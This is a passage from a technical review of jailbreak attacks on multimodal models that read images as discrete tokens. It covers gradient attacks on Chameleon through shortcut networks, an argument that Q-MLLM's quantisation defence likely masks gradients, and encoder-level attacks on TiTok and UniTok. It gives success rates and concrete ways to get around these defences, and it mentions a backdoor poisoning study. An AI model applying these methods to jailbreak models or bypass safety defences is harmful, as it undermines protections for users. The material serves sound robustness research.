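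The one-hot shortcut instead imitates the quantiser's choice. A one-hot list has a 1 in the position of the chosen token and a 0 everywhere else. The network produces a score for each of 16,384 positions, twice the codebook size given in *MoMa*, and turns the scores into positive weights p_k that add up to 1. The language model then receives the weighted blend

Σ p_k · v_k

If nearly all the weight is on one token, the blend is almost identical to what the real tokeniser would have supplied.

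The two versions of the shortcut give the attacker different amounts of freedom. Suppose there are only two tokens, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The real tokeniser can supply only one or the other. The one-hot shortcut can also supply blends of the two, such as (0.7, 0.3). The embedding shortcut's design would even allow (3, −2), which is far from both tokens and every blend of them. The network learned to behave like the tokeniser on ordinary images, but an attack searches for unusual ones and may well find some on which the network behaves differently.

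An attacker needs white-box access to train either shortcut. The embedding version depends on the language model's table of vectors, so the attacker would have to train a new one for each language model. The one-hot version learns only what the quantiser does, so in principle it can work with any model that uses the same tokeniser.

### Success with the shortcut and with the real tokeniser

The test requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests. Rando and colleagues used 20 to develop attacks and tested on the other 80. They put no limit on how much an image could change, so a margin could protect the model only if no change to the image could make the encoder produce the other tokens.

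GCG and the image attacks used the same loss, which rewarded a compliant opening. The shares of requests on which each attack succeeded were:

| Attack | With the shortcut in the model | With the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Images made with the one-hot shortcut | 71.3% (57 of 80) | 47.5% (38 of 80) |
| Images made with the embedding shortcut | 70.0% (56 of 80) | 0% (0 of 80) |
| Text made with GCG | not applicable | 63.8% (51 of 80) |

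The results in the first column come from a version of Chameleon that nobody runs, in which the attacker has replaced the quantiser with a different network. Someone who can do that controls the weights, and could just as well retrain the model to stop refusing. The results do show that the language model's safety training holds up badly when image input can vary continuously. This matches what Carlini and colleagues had found for adapter-based models, and the embedding shortcut more or less turns Chameleon into one.

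The second column applies to an attacker who sends a picture to somebody else's copy of Chameleon, and there text jailbreaks outperform images. Rando and colleagues report the opposite, based on success rates of 71.3% for images with the shortcut and 63.8% for text. However, GCG's text consists of real tokens from the start and needs no shortcut, so it should be compared with the 47.5% that images achieve without one. The images' lead with the shortcut was only six requests out of 80, which could easily be chance. Their 13-request deficit with the real tokeniser is harder to explain that way.

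The compute comparison needs a similar caveat, because on the unmodified model the image attack used less compute but was also less successful. By the paper's measure, compute was 400,000 for optimising an image and 1,060,000 for optimising text with GCG, so the image attack used about 38% as much (the paper rounds this to three times less). The saving is plausible, because a single gradient updates every pixel, while GCG tries many candidate swaps at each step.

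The 72.5% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from a separate experiment with a universal image. Rando and colleagues used the embedding shortcut to optimise one image on 10 or 20 of the held-out requests, then tried it with all 80 test requests. It worked on 58. An attacker could therefore make such an image once and reuse it with requests it was never optimised for. They don't state next to the result whether the image went through the real tokeniser, but images made this way never worked through it in the main test. The 72.5% therefore almost certainly applies to the modified model too, not to a picture that someone uploads to the real one.

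### Why one kind of image survived

The difference between 47.5% and 0% probably arises because the embedding shortcut allows the attack more freedom than the one-hot shortcut does. With the embedding shortcut, the attack can produce vectors that correspond to no token. When the real quantiser is restored, it assigns each encoder output to a token, and the language model receives a sequence that was never tried during the attack. The one-hot shortcut restricts the search to blends of real tokens, so its images are more likely to keep working when a single token replaces each blend. Its successes still fell by about a third, from 57 to 38.

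Athalye and colleagues had met the same problem when they used a smooth substitute in both passes against thermometer encoding. BPDA worked far better there, and a similar approach might improve on 47.5% here. An attacker could run each image through Chameleon's real tokeniser, compute the loss on the resulting reply, and use the shortcut only to estimate the gradient. The loss would then reflect only inputs the real model can receive. But the search might be much less stable, because a small change in the image could alter many of the 1,024 tokens at once.

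The embedding shortcut failed on every request, even though working images existed for at least 38 of the 80. Images from both shortcuts were tested on the same tokeniser, language model and requests, with no limit on the changes. A researcher who had tried only the embedding shortcut could have wrongly concluded from its failures that Chameleon's quantiser was an excellent defence. For those 38 or more requests, the quantiser made a working image harder to find but did not prevent one.

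The other 42 requests are harder to interpret. An unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed, but a jailbreak might not, because Chameleon may refuse some requests whatever image comes with them. Safety training can't account for all of the failures, though, since GCG's text got past the refusal on 51 requests. Either the image search missed solutions, or some of the model's weaknesses can be reached through text tokens but not through image tokens.

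### How much depended on one setting

The one-hot shortcut has a setting that controls how smoothly it blends tokens. Rando and colleagues varied this setting while keeping the model, tokeniser and harmful requests the same, and found that the attack's success rate ranged from 12.9% to 71.3%.

A case with two tokens shows why such a setting matters. Give the first token a score of 2 and the second a score of 0, and call the smoothing setting τ. With the standard formula for turning scores into weights, the first token gets

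p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2/τ))

At τ = 1, the weight is 0.88 and responds to a change in either score at a rate of about 0.1, so the gradient is usable. At τ = 0.1, the weight is 0.999999998 and the rate is about 0.00000002. The shortcut is then an almost perfect copy of the quantiser and has the same problem, because the gradient has almost vanished. At τ = 10, the weight is 0.55 and the rate is about 0.025, so the gradient is usable again, but the language model receives a nearly even mixture of two tokens, which it would never see in normal use.

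So an attacker has to trade off a faithful copy against a useful gradient. The setting that works best with the shortcut in place may not produce the images most likely to keep working in the real model. Less blending during the search should help them do so. The 47.5% result may therefore understate what the same method could achieve if tuned for the unmodified model.

The wide range also shows that an evaluation can badly underestimate the attack. Someone who ran it once with a poor setting would have measured about 13%, less than a fifth of what the method could achieve. Tramèr and colleagues had seen the same problem with classifier defences. When a developer reports that a token-based model resisted a gradient attack, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how hard the evaluators tried to make the attack work.

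### Other models and the Circuit Breakers defence

Rando and colleagues found that the images did not transfer to Chameleon-30B, a larger model from the same family, or to LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model.

We can't credit the quantiser for this lack of transfer, because LLaVA-1.6 has no quantiser in its image path, and optimised jailbreak images also transfer poorly between models with continuous image features. Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found in *FORCE* that such images tend to depend on quirks of the model they were made on, so even tiny changes to its weights can make them fail. Because the images don't transfer, an attacker targeting Chameleon needs the weights of that particular model or one very close to it.

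A defence inside the language model had a much larger effect than the tokeniser. Circuit Breakers is a fine-tuning method that changes a model's internal representations of harmful content, so that its output breaks down when it starts to produce any. Rando and colleagues applied a version trained only on text attacks. The attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 0.0% for one-hot images, from 70.0% to 3.8% (three of 80 requests) for embedding images, and from 63.8% to 10.0% for GCG. Embedding images never worked through the real tokeniser, so the researchers must have left the shortcut in. The defence therefore held up even when the attacker had a smooth path from the pixels to the reply.

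It makes sense that a defence trained on text also works on images, because Circuit Breakers acts on what the model is about to output, which is much the same whether an adversarial image or adversarial text prompted it. However, the results only cover particular attacks. The usual loss optimises for a compliant opening, while Circuit Breakers disrupts the harmful content itself, so an adaptive attacker would probably choose a loss that targets the model's internal representations directly. The history of classifier defences suggests that this would recover some of the lost attack success, but these results don't show how much.

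### Attacks since 2024

As of November 2026, there appears to be no later published attack that uses gradients to jailbreak Chameleon through its real tokeniser and does better than 47.5%. There also appears to be none on Emu3 or Show-o, two later models that work with image tokens. The gap between the shortcut and the real tokeniser therefore remains, mostly because hardly anyone has worked on it. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for models that both read and generate images, describes safety research on such models as still limited.

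The closest later work is by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who in February 2026 attacked UniTok-MLLM, which combines the discrete image tokeniser UniTok with the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They chose a target sentence and altered the image over 2,000 steps to make the model more likely to write it, using a straight-through estimator to pass the gradient through the quantiser. The forward pass therefore used real tokens at every step, so the finished image did not depend on a shortcut that would later be removed. They also limited each colour value to a change of four brightness levels (ε = 4/255), whereas Rando and colleagues had allowed changes of any size.

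In the paper's three examples, the model described the original photograph correctly but wrote the target sentence word for word when given the altered version. One target was an instruction to transfer money to an account, and another was a false warning that markets were crashing. Neither the missing gradient nor the margin protected the model on those images.

Three examples show that an attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The task also differed from a jailbreak, since the user had asked for a caption, which the model had no reason to refuse, and the attacker only had to replace one short text with another. Getting a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request in detail may be harder. Still, the result makes it difficult to argue that Chameleon's 47.5% reflects a natural ceiling for models that read images as tokens. A direct test would apply the same kind of attack,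 with the real quantiser in the forward pass, to a token-based model that reliably refuses harmful requests, and count how many refusals it overturns.

Attacks can also work without gradients. *IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one multimodal model, MiniGPT-4, to attack another. MiniGPT-4 wrote a jailbreak text and a description of an accompanying image, an image generator produced the image, and MiniGPT-4 revised both after seeing the target's reply. The researchers ran seven lines of attack for each goal, with three rounds each. They developed the text and images against a copy of MiniGPT-4 and sent them unchanged to other models. Against Chameleon, the attack succeeded on 75% of 100 harmful goals, as judged by people, compared with 16% for the plain requests. MM-SafetyBench, an older black-box method that also pairs images with rewritten text, reached 22%.

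The same attack succeeded on 82% of goals against LLaVA and 88% against InstructBLIP, neither of which turns images into discrete tokens. It succeeded slightly less often against Chameleon, but the models differ in so many other ways that the tokeniser may not be the reason. There is little reason to expect a quantiser to help here, because it is designed to preserve what a picture shows, and this attack relies on what the pictures show together with the text beside them.

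Athalye and colleagues treated a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one as a warning sign, and the black-box attack's 75% is well above the gradient attack's 47.5%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used different requests, judged success differently and, most importantly, rewrote the text as well as the image. But the figures suggest that the 2024 gradient attack fell well short of what is possible against Chameleon.

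*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) takes a different approach and poisons the training data of Liquid, another token-based model. This plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The attacker doesn't need the gradient of a loss with respect to an input image, so it doesn't matter whether the quantiser lets gradients through.

Chameleon's tokeniser may matter beyond Chameleon. Li and colleagues list two later models built on it, Lumina-mGPT and UniToken. If a later model reads images through the same tokeniser, a picture produces the same tokens as in Chameleon, and an attacker could reuse a one-hot shortcut without training a new one. The jailbreak images would probably have to be optimised again, since they transferred poorly to Chameleon-30B.

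Other developers have moved away from reading images as discrete tokens. Janus-Pro, for example, has separate paths for understanding and generating images, and only the generating path uses a quantiser. A gradient attack on image understanding in such a model goes through a continuous encoder with no quantising step, as in LLaVA, even though the model uses discrete tokens to generate images.

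## Q-MLLM: vector quantisation built in as a defence

Chameleon's developers gave it image tokens so that it could generate pictures, and any protection was a by-product. *Q-MLLM*, by Wei Zhao and three colleagues at Singapore Management University, adds a quantiser to LLaVA-1.5, a model that works without one, to make it safer. The paper was first released in November 2025 and presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. When a gradient attack could alter the image without limit, the original model withstood 26.2% of harmful requests and the quantised model withstood all of them.

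Q-MLLM reports the strongest published result for quantisation as a defence against jailbreaks. But Zhao and colleagues don't say which gradient their attacks used, and their loss curves suggest that the attacks had stopped making progress.

### Two codebooks and a filter

LLaVA-1.5 and Q-MLLM both start by passing an image through the CLIP encoder, which divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches and outputs a vector for each, plus one that summarises the whole image. A projection layer then maps these vectors into the language model's input space. LLaVA-1.5 discards the summary vector and passes on the patch vectors unchanged, whereas Q-MLLM replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,000 codebook vectors and the summary vector with the nearest of 128.

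Each choice among 16,000 vectors takes about 14 bits, so Q-MLLM's language model receives about 8,000 bits per image. Q-MLLM therefore discards more detail than Chameleon, which uses 13,312 bits per image.

In one respect, Q-MLLM is easier to attack than Chameleon, for which Rando and colleagues had to train a shortcut network before they could use gradients. Q-MLLM's quantiser comes after the projection layer, and its codebook vectors go directly into the language model. The quantiser's input and output vectors have the same dimensions, so an attacker can use the straight-through estimator to copy the gradient across without training a network.

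The whole-image code feeds a separate filter. Zhao and colleagues built it by running 850 labelled images through the model: 500 neutral ones and 50 for each of seven categories (pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives). They marked a code as harmful if more than 60% of the images assigned to it belonged to one of the seven categories. When a user's image is assigned a marked code, Q-MLLM refuses immediately, without passing the image to the language model and regardless of the user's text.

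### How the model learns its codebooks

Training has two stages. In the first, Zhao and colleagues froze CLIP and the language model, and trained the projection layer and both codebooks on about 558,000 images with captions. The loss was

L = L_text + 0.5 · (L_patch + L_image) + 0.1 · L_caption

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the words of the caption. L_patch and L_image are the losses for the two quantisers. Each combines a term that moves the chosen codebook vector towards the projected vector with a commitment term, weighted 0.25, that moves the projected vector towards the codebook vector. L_caption is the squared distance between the quantised whole-image vector and the language model's representation of the caption. It encourages images with similar captions to share a code, which the filter depends on. In the second stage, the researchers froze the projection and the codebooks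 and trained the language model on about 665,000 conversations to teach it to work with quantised images.

L_text can only improve the projection layer if a gradient passes back through the patch quantiser. Zhao and colleagues write that they used a gradient approximation for this. They don't name it, but the straight-through estimator is the standard choice. Training therefore passes approximate gradients through the same step that is supposed to block gradients in an attack.

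This training used no adversarial images and left CLIP unchanged. The method does not make the encoder less sensitive to small changes in an image, although that sensitivity largely determines how much protection a quantiser's margins can give.

### Results and costs

The researchers tested two white-box attacks. ImgJP optimises an image so that the model starts its reply by agreeing, and they ran it with 520 harmful requests. VAA optimises an image to make toxic text more likely, and they ran it with 40. They also tested two attacks that use no gradients. FigStep writes the harmful request into the picture, and MM-SafetyBench uses generated pictures of harmful subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful, and the defence success rate is the share it judged harmless. A garbled reply can therefore count as a success for the defence.

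| Model | ImgJP, ε = 8 | ImgJP, ε = 16 | ImgJP, no limit | VAA, no limit | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.5% | 54.4% | 26.2% | 50.0% | 43.0% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with CAT | 99.0% | 84.0% | 83.1% | 95.0% | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with ETA | 96.1% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 84.1% |
| Q-MLLM-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| Q-MLLM-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
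| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 53.7% | 33.2% | 55.0% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
| Q-InstructBLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 87.8% |

CAT is a form of adversarial training for the language model, and ETA checks both the image and the finished reply. Q-MLLM-8B uses a newer language model, Llama 3, and Q-InstructBLIP applies the same method to InstructBLIP. With VAA, 97.5% means one failure in 40. Because the sample is so small, the true failure rate could be as high as about 13%.

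The filter was tested separately on unaltered harmful pictures, which the model was asked to describe. Q-MLLM-7B withstood 75.9% of these on average, compared with 1.0% for LLaVA-1.5, and wrongly flagged 3.6% of neutral images. This result is useful, but it measures how well the filter classifies ordinary pictures. It gives little evidence about gradient attacks, because nobody altered the harmful pictures to get them past the filter.

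The defence slows replies and training only slightly. An average reply took 1.18 seconds instead of 1.13, and a pass through the first stage of training took 15.5 hours instead of 14.8. Accuracy fell on some tasks. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the average score dropped from 83.3 to 78.9. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual conversation, it dropped from 29.2 to 27.9. Further training on a better dataset brought Q-MLLM-7B slightly above LLaVA-1.5 on both, but LLaVA-1.5 did not get the extra data, and Zhao and colleagues give no attack results for the improved version.

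### A gradient attack that changed nothing

Q-MLLM-7B's single VAA failure was on a request that it also answered without any image. Zhao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the fault lay in the language model's safety training, not in the quantiser. When they edited the language model to refuse the request, the score rose to 100%.

The attack did not reduce the number of requests that Q-MLLM-7B refused. The model refused 39 of the 40 requests without images, and also refused 39 with images that a white-box attacker had optimised without limit.

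Attacks using images made without gradients succeeded more often. Q-MLLM-7B withstood every FigStep and MM-SafetyBench request in text form, but 3.4% and 3.5% of them, respectively, succeeded when the images were included. Against Q-MLLM-8B, these attacks succeeded 7.6% and 9.6% of the time, while the gradient-based ImgJP never did. Athalye and colleagues listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a warning sign of gradient masking. The comparison is imperfect, because the attacks used different requests and FigStep moves the harmful part out of the text. Still, a good white-box attack should do at least as well on the same requests, because an attacker with the weights and no limit on the image could submit a FigStep image or start the search from one.

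### Which gradient did the attacker use?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the 100% to the quantiser's "stop-gradient operation", which they say blocks the path an attacker needs. A stop-gradient is an instruction to the software that computes derivatives. White-box attackers run their own copy of the model, so they can remove the instruction without changing the model's replies.

The loss curves suggest that the path wasn't blocked anyway. The researchers ran ImgJP for 2,000 steps on one harmful request, with no limit on the image. On LLaVA-1.5 the loss fell steadily and was below 50 after 500 steps. On Q-MLLM the result depended on the step size:

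- With steps of one brightness level, the loss fell for about 250 steps and then stayed flat.
- With steps of four levels, it changed by larger amounts and took about 500 steps to settle.
- With steps of half a level, it barely moved, and it settled at a much higher value.

If the attack had used the quantiser's true derivative, which is zero, the image would never have changed and the curve would have been flat from the first step. Some approximate gradient almost certainly reached the pixels, most likely the one used in training, but Zhao and colleagues don't specify which. Neither the main text nor the six appendices describe a straight-through attack, another form of BPDA, or any gradient-free search, and the bibliography doesn't include Athalye and colleagues' work.

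The falling loss also shows that the attack was changing tokens. With the text held fixed, the loss can change only if at least one patch token does, because those tokens are all that the language model receives from the image. So the margins did not keep the tokens fixed, at least in this run. The researchers don't report how many of the 576 tokens changed or whether they kept changing after the loss levelled off.

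### What a flat loss curve is worth

An attack adds its steps together, so it can push a patch vector into another cell even when each step is too small to do so alone. Zhao and colleagues' explanation, that small steps fail because they are too small to do this, holds only for a single step. In the toy model with one input and two tokens, the first step changed nothing and the second flipped the token. Here, 2,000 steps of half a level could move a pixel through the full brightness range almost four times. If the gradient had kept pointing in a useful direction, small steps would have slowed the attack but not stopped it.

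The approximate gradient probably kept changing direction or pointed towards tokens that didn't help, so the image moved back and forth without progress. The limits on pixel brightness are a less likely explanation. There are 255 levels between black and full brightness, so with steps of four levels, these limits would have flattened the curve after about 64 steps, not 500.

None of the three runs had a limit, so all could reach the same set of images. The run with the smallest steps ended at a much higher loss than the others, so it must have missed images with lower loss. The other two may have missed some as well. Mądry and colleagues trusted projected gradient descent on ordinary classifiers because repeated starts ended at very similar losses. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated starts, and the dependence on step size is a reason not to trust their search.

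*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) shows that a stalled loss can be misleading. It uses neural audio codecs to defend speech recognisers. The codecs compress speech into tokens with residual vector quantisation, then rebuild the waveform and pass it to an ordinary recogniser. The recogniser Whisper got 5.25% of words wrong on clean recordings and 76.8% under attack with no defence, at an attack budget of 0.005 on a scale where the loudest sample is 1.

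With the EnCodec codec in front of Whisper, a BPDA attack that treated the whole codec as the identity produced an error rate of only 7.1%. This is weak evidence of protection, because the attacker's loss barely changed, and an attack that ignored the codec entirely and had only a fifth of the budget produced more errors (10.5%).

Prescott and colleagues then tried a better substitute for the quantiser. Instead of choosing the nearest codebook vector, it blends them with weights that depend on distance:

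w_j = exp( −‖r − e_j‖² / τ ) / Σ_i exp( −‖r − e_i‖² / τ )

Here r is the vector to be quantised, e_j is a codebook vector, and τ is a setting that the attack gradually lowers so that the blend approaches a single choice. The researchers tested the finished recordings on the real codec. The loss moved much further than with BPDA, and the error rates were substantially higher when the codec used a small or medium number of codebooks. The codec was the same in both tests, so much of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the first attack.

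Q-MLLM might hold up better, because Prescott and colleagues only had to spoil a transcript in any way, which is easier than making a model comply with a harmful request. Their BPDA attack was also cruder than a straight-through attack on Q-MLLM would be, since it replaced the gradients of the encoder and decoder as well as the quantiser's. But the blending method would be easy to apply to Q-MLLM, whose language model can take a blend of codebook vectors as input. The attacker would have to move the blend towards single codebook vectors before finishing, because images that depend on inputs the real quantiser never produces can fail badly, as they did on Chameleon.

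An attacker can also leave the quantiser out of the gradient calculation. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) attacked the continuous vectors before the quantiser, which in turn changed the tokens. Against Q-MLLM, an attacker could adapt this into a two-step search that doesn't need the quantiser's derivative. They would first look for a set of patch tokens that makes the language model comply, much as GCG looks for text tokens, and then for an image whose patches are quantised to those tokens. It is unclear whether such an image exists, since CLIP may be unable to produce some combinations of tokens.

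### Other explanations for the score

The filter may account for some of the 100%. Zhao and colleagues report no attack with the filter switched off, and they don't say how many attacked images it rejected. It flags few ordinary pictures, so it probably played a small part at ε = 8, where an attacked image still looks much like the original. An image altered without limit may look like nothing in the training data, and its whole-image code is hard to predict. If ImgJP reused one optimised image for many requests, a single rejected image would have counted as a success for the defence on all of them, because the filter ignores the text.

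The language models may also have differed. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues say that Q-MLLM-7B uses "Llama2-7B", but they cite Vicuna. If they meant Vicuna, the comparison is fair in this respect. If they meant the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta trained extensively to refuse harmful requests, part of the improvement probably came from the language model. If they meant the raw version of Llama 2, which has no such training, Q-MLLM's near-perfect refusals without images would be surprising.

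Q-MLLM-7B may differ from LLaVA-1.5 in more than quantisation. It scored 66.2% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, compared with 61.2% for LLaVA-1.5. Quantisation only removes information from the image, so it is unlikely to explain the five-point gain. A different language model or differences in training could explain it.

The figure most needed here is how often LLaVA-1.5 refuses the same requests without an image, but it is missing. If the model already answers many of them, part of the gap between 26.2% and 100% is unrelated to gradients.

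Q-InstructBLIP is a partial check. InstructBLIP went from 33.2% to 100% against unlimited ImgJP, and from 55.0% to 97.5% against VAA. If Zhao and colleagues kept its original language model, which they don't state, a change of language model can't explain those gains. The filter or the new training still could, since Q-InstructBLIP has both. Isolating the quantiser would require training two models on the same data with the same language model, one with the patch quantiser and one without, removing the filter from both, and using an attack designed for each.

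### A limited codebook and a hard objective

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee robustness against random search, which needs no gradient. They name three such methods from research on image classifiers and object detectors. But they argue that jailbreaking a multimodal model is much harder than fooling a classifier, because the objective is complex, the model is large, and the attacker can only use the 16,000 patch vectors in the codebook.

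The limit of 16,000 codes applies to each of 576 patches separately, so the attacker still has about 8,000 bits to work with. That is about 25 times what GCG had in its text attack on Chameleon, which succeeded on most requests. Chameleon's image codebook is about half the size of Q-MLLM's, and attack images still succeeded on nearly half of the requests after passing through the real tokeniser. Chameleon gave the attacker more positions and has a different encoder, so this doesn't show that Q-MLLM would do as badly, but a codebook of this size clearly doesn't guarantee protection.

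Zhao and colleagues are right that the objective is hard, and random search might well fail for that reason. But an attacker faces the same objective on LLaVA-1.5, whose language model is about the same size, and ImgJP succeeded there on 73.8% of requests. The quantiser adds a bad gradient and a restricted set of inputs. Only the restriction would still apply to a better attack, and the experiments don't measure its effect separately.

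If an attack that can change the image without limit fails, that is weaker evidence of masking in a jailbreak defence than in a classifier, as the Chameleon results showed. A defence can also score about the same at every budget for legitimate reasons. ECSO, which has the model check its own reply for harm, scored 87.3% against ImgJP at both limited budgets and 86.9% with no limit. Because ECSO acts on the reply, it can work however much the attacker changes the image.

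A margin can't explain why the patch quantiser would hold when an attack may change the picture completely. Either the search was poor, or no picture that Q-MLLM can represent would have overturned those refusals. The second is hard to believe for all 520 requests, because FigStep and MM-SafetyBench pictures worked for some of the requests in those benchmarks. This, the stalled loss and the greater success of black-box attacks make gradient masking the most likely explanation for at least part of the score.

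### Later tests and related defences

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on Q-MLLM, although its code is public and the missing tests would take fairly little compute.

Results for related defences are mixed. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests JPEG compression, which also rounds away detail, on an agent that reads web pages with Qwen3-VL. With compression, the robustness score was 40.0 against images optimised on the undefended model but 8.3 against an adaptive attack, so most of the apparent protection depended on the attacker ignoring the compression.

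The best evidence in favour of compression as a defence comes from Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*. They built strong white-box and adaptive attacks against several learned compression models, which process an image before it reaches a classifier. The attacks broke the models whose reconstructions looked unrealistic, but models that produced realistic images were much harder to attack, and the analysis indicated that gradient masking was not the cause. This suggests that a lossy step can give real protection. But the protection seemed to come from reconstructing a realistic image, whereas Q-MLLM passes the quantised vectors straight to the language model without reconstructing an image.

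*QCLR* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes a similar defence for a much smaller task, recognising human actions from the positions of joints. The defence rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.1, then quantises the network's internal features with several codebooks, because a single codebook severely reduced accuracy. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also tested their defence against attacks that search for harmful changes to the input without using gradients, and they report substantial gains in robustness against these too. Those gains can't come from a missing gradient, since these attacks don't need one. They may not carry over to jailbreaks, because an action recogniser only picks a label from a fixed list.

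Other researchers have focused on the encoder. Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned image tokenisers on attacked images and left the rest of each model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues trained a speech tokeniser on noisy and attacked recordings, with clean recordings as the target. Both methods aim to keep the encoder's output stable when someone alters the input. That stability would make a quantiser's margins more useful, and neither method depends on hiding the gradient.

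Zhao and colleagues have since released a second version of *Q-MLLM*, built on the image tokeniser UniTok. They report the same 98.4% average success against jailbreaks and a slightly better 78.4% against harmful pictures. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a straight-through attack to make UniTok-MLLM, which has the same tokeniser, write chosen sentences. An attacker can therefore get a useful gradient through UniTok, but the same attack might not work on the new *Q-MLLM*, which has its own language model training and a filter.

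## TiTok, FlexTok and UniTok: attacks on the encoder in front of the quantiser

A gradient attack can target the encoder's output, which the quantiser then maps to different tokens, as Zhang and colleagues' attack on speech tokenisers did. In February 2026, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried this on three general-purpose tokenisers, TiTok, FlexTok and UniTok. They also attacked whole models, using a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the quantiser. These end-to-end attacks changed each colour value by at most two brightness levels (ε = 2/255) and cut the average accuracy of undefended models built on TiTok and UniTok to between 0% and 10%.

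### The three tokenisers

TiTok compresses images about twice as much as Chameleon's tokeniser. It turns a 256 by 256 pixel image into 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, or 1,664 bits, about 945 times fewer bits than the raw pixels take up. TiTok, introduced in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (2024), arranges its tokens in a sequence instead of a grid, so a token need not describe one particular patch. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested TiTok inside FuseLIP, a model that turns an image, a text or both into a single vector and compares these vectors to classify or retrieve images. One encoder reads the image and text tokens together, and FuseLIP's developers kept TiTok frozen while they trained that encoder (*FuseLIP*, 2025).

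UniTok keeps far more detail. It uses eight codebooks of 4,096 entries at each position, so a picture of the same size, cut into 256 patches, becomes about 24,600 bits. Its developers trained it both to reconstruct images and to match them with captions, so it can classify images without a language model. UniTok-MLLM uses its tokens to answer questions and write captions.

FlexTok can vary the number of tokens per image and uses finite scalar quantisation. *FlexTok* (2025) lists 8, 8, 8, 5, 5 and 5 rounding levels, which makes 64,000 possible tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested FlexTok only with a simple classifier on top, because it was not part of a larger model.

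### An attack that stops before the quantiser

The attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that solves

maximise over δ: Σ_i ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖², with no value of δ larger than ε

Here h_i is the encoder's output at position i, before quantisation. The sum measures how far the altered image's vectors have moved from those of the original. Its derivative with respect to the pixels contains the derivative of the encoder, but not the derivative of the quantiser, which is the one that is zero. (At δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero too, so the search has to start from a slightly randomised image.)

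This feature attack requires only the encoder's weights, not the codebook, the correct label, the user's question or the language model. It takes little compute because it doesn't run the language model, which typically has 10 to 100 times as many parameters as the tokeniser. And because the attack doesn't depend on what happens to the tokens afterwards, one altered image may disrupt several models that share a tokeniser.

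The end-to-end attack starts from a loss on the model's final answer and uses the straight-through estimator to pass the gradient through the quantiser. This is easier on UniTok-MLLM than on Chameleon, which required a shortcut network. *UniTok* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reuses the tokeniser's codebook vectors and maps them into the language model with a small network, so a gradient can travel back from the language model to the codebook vectors, where the estimator is applied.

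### How much accuracy was left

Both attacks used APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. For classification, the end-to-end test was AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks that includes APGD. For question answering, Bhagwatkar and colleagues combined an attack on the correct answer with two that tried to make the model answer "maybe" or "word". The percentages of correct answers, averaged over the datasets for each task, were:

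| Model and task | No attack | End-to-end, 2/255 | End-to-end, 4/255 | Feature attack, 2/255 | Feature attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP, classification and retrieval | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 | not reported | not reported |
| FuseLIP, Imagenette only | 93.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 70.5 | 37.6 |
| UniTok, classification | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| UniTok-MLLM, question answering | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 39.2 | 34.9 |

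Imagenette is an easy set of photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. FuseLIP scored lower than that under the end-to-end attack, even though TiTok had discarded more than 99.8% of the bits in each image. Heavy compression evidently doesn't stop an attacker from controlling the bits that remain.

The feature attack was nearly as strong as the end-to-end attack on UniTok's classifications but much weaker on FuseLIP. The attack moves the vectors in the direction the encoder is most sensitive to, which may not change the answer. If Bhagwatkar and colleagues had run only this attack, FuseLIP would have looked substantially robust, with 70.5% at the smaller budget.

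Question-answering accuracy levelled off under the feature attack and was still 29.8% at 16/255, four times the larger budget in the table. A likely reason is that a language model can answer some questions correctly from the wording alone, particularly yes-or-no questions. The feature attack can destroy the information the model gets from the picture, but it doesn't steer the model towards a wrong answer.

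### Borrowing the meaning of another picture

An attacker can instead move the vectors towards those of a chosen target image. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this to UniTok with a budget of 4/255 and 2,000 steps. In their three examples, UniTok-MLLM captioned the altered photograph as if it were the target, even though the attack had not used the language model. One caption described a bowl of fruit as a dog resting among autumn leaves.

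This version of the attack can only take its content from an existing picture. The end-to-end attack was used to make UniTok-MLLM write an exact sentence, such as the false market warning described earlier.

The two attacks also affect the image decoded from the tokens differently. After a targeted feature attack on UniTok, the decoded image contained visible elements of the target, and the classifier mislabelled it as well. After a targeted end-to-end attack, the decoded image still looked like the original and the classifier labelled it correctly, although it mislabelled the attacked image. Inspecting the decoded image would therefore not reliably expose an attack.

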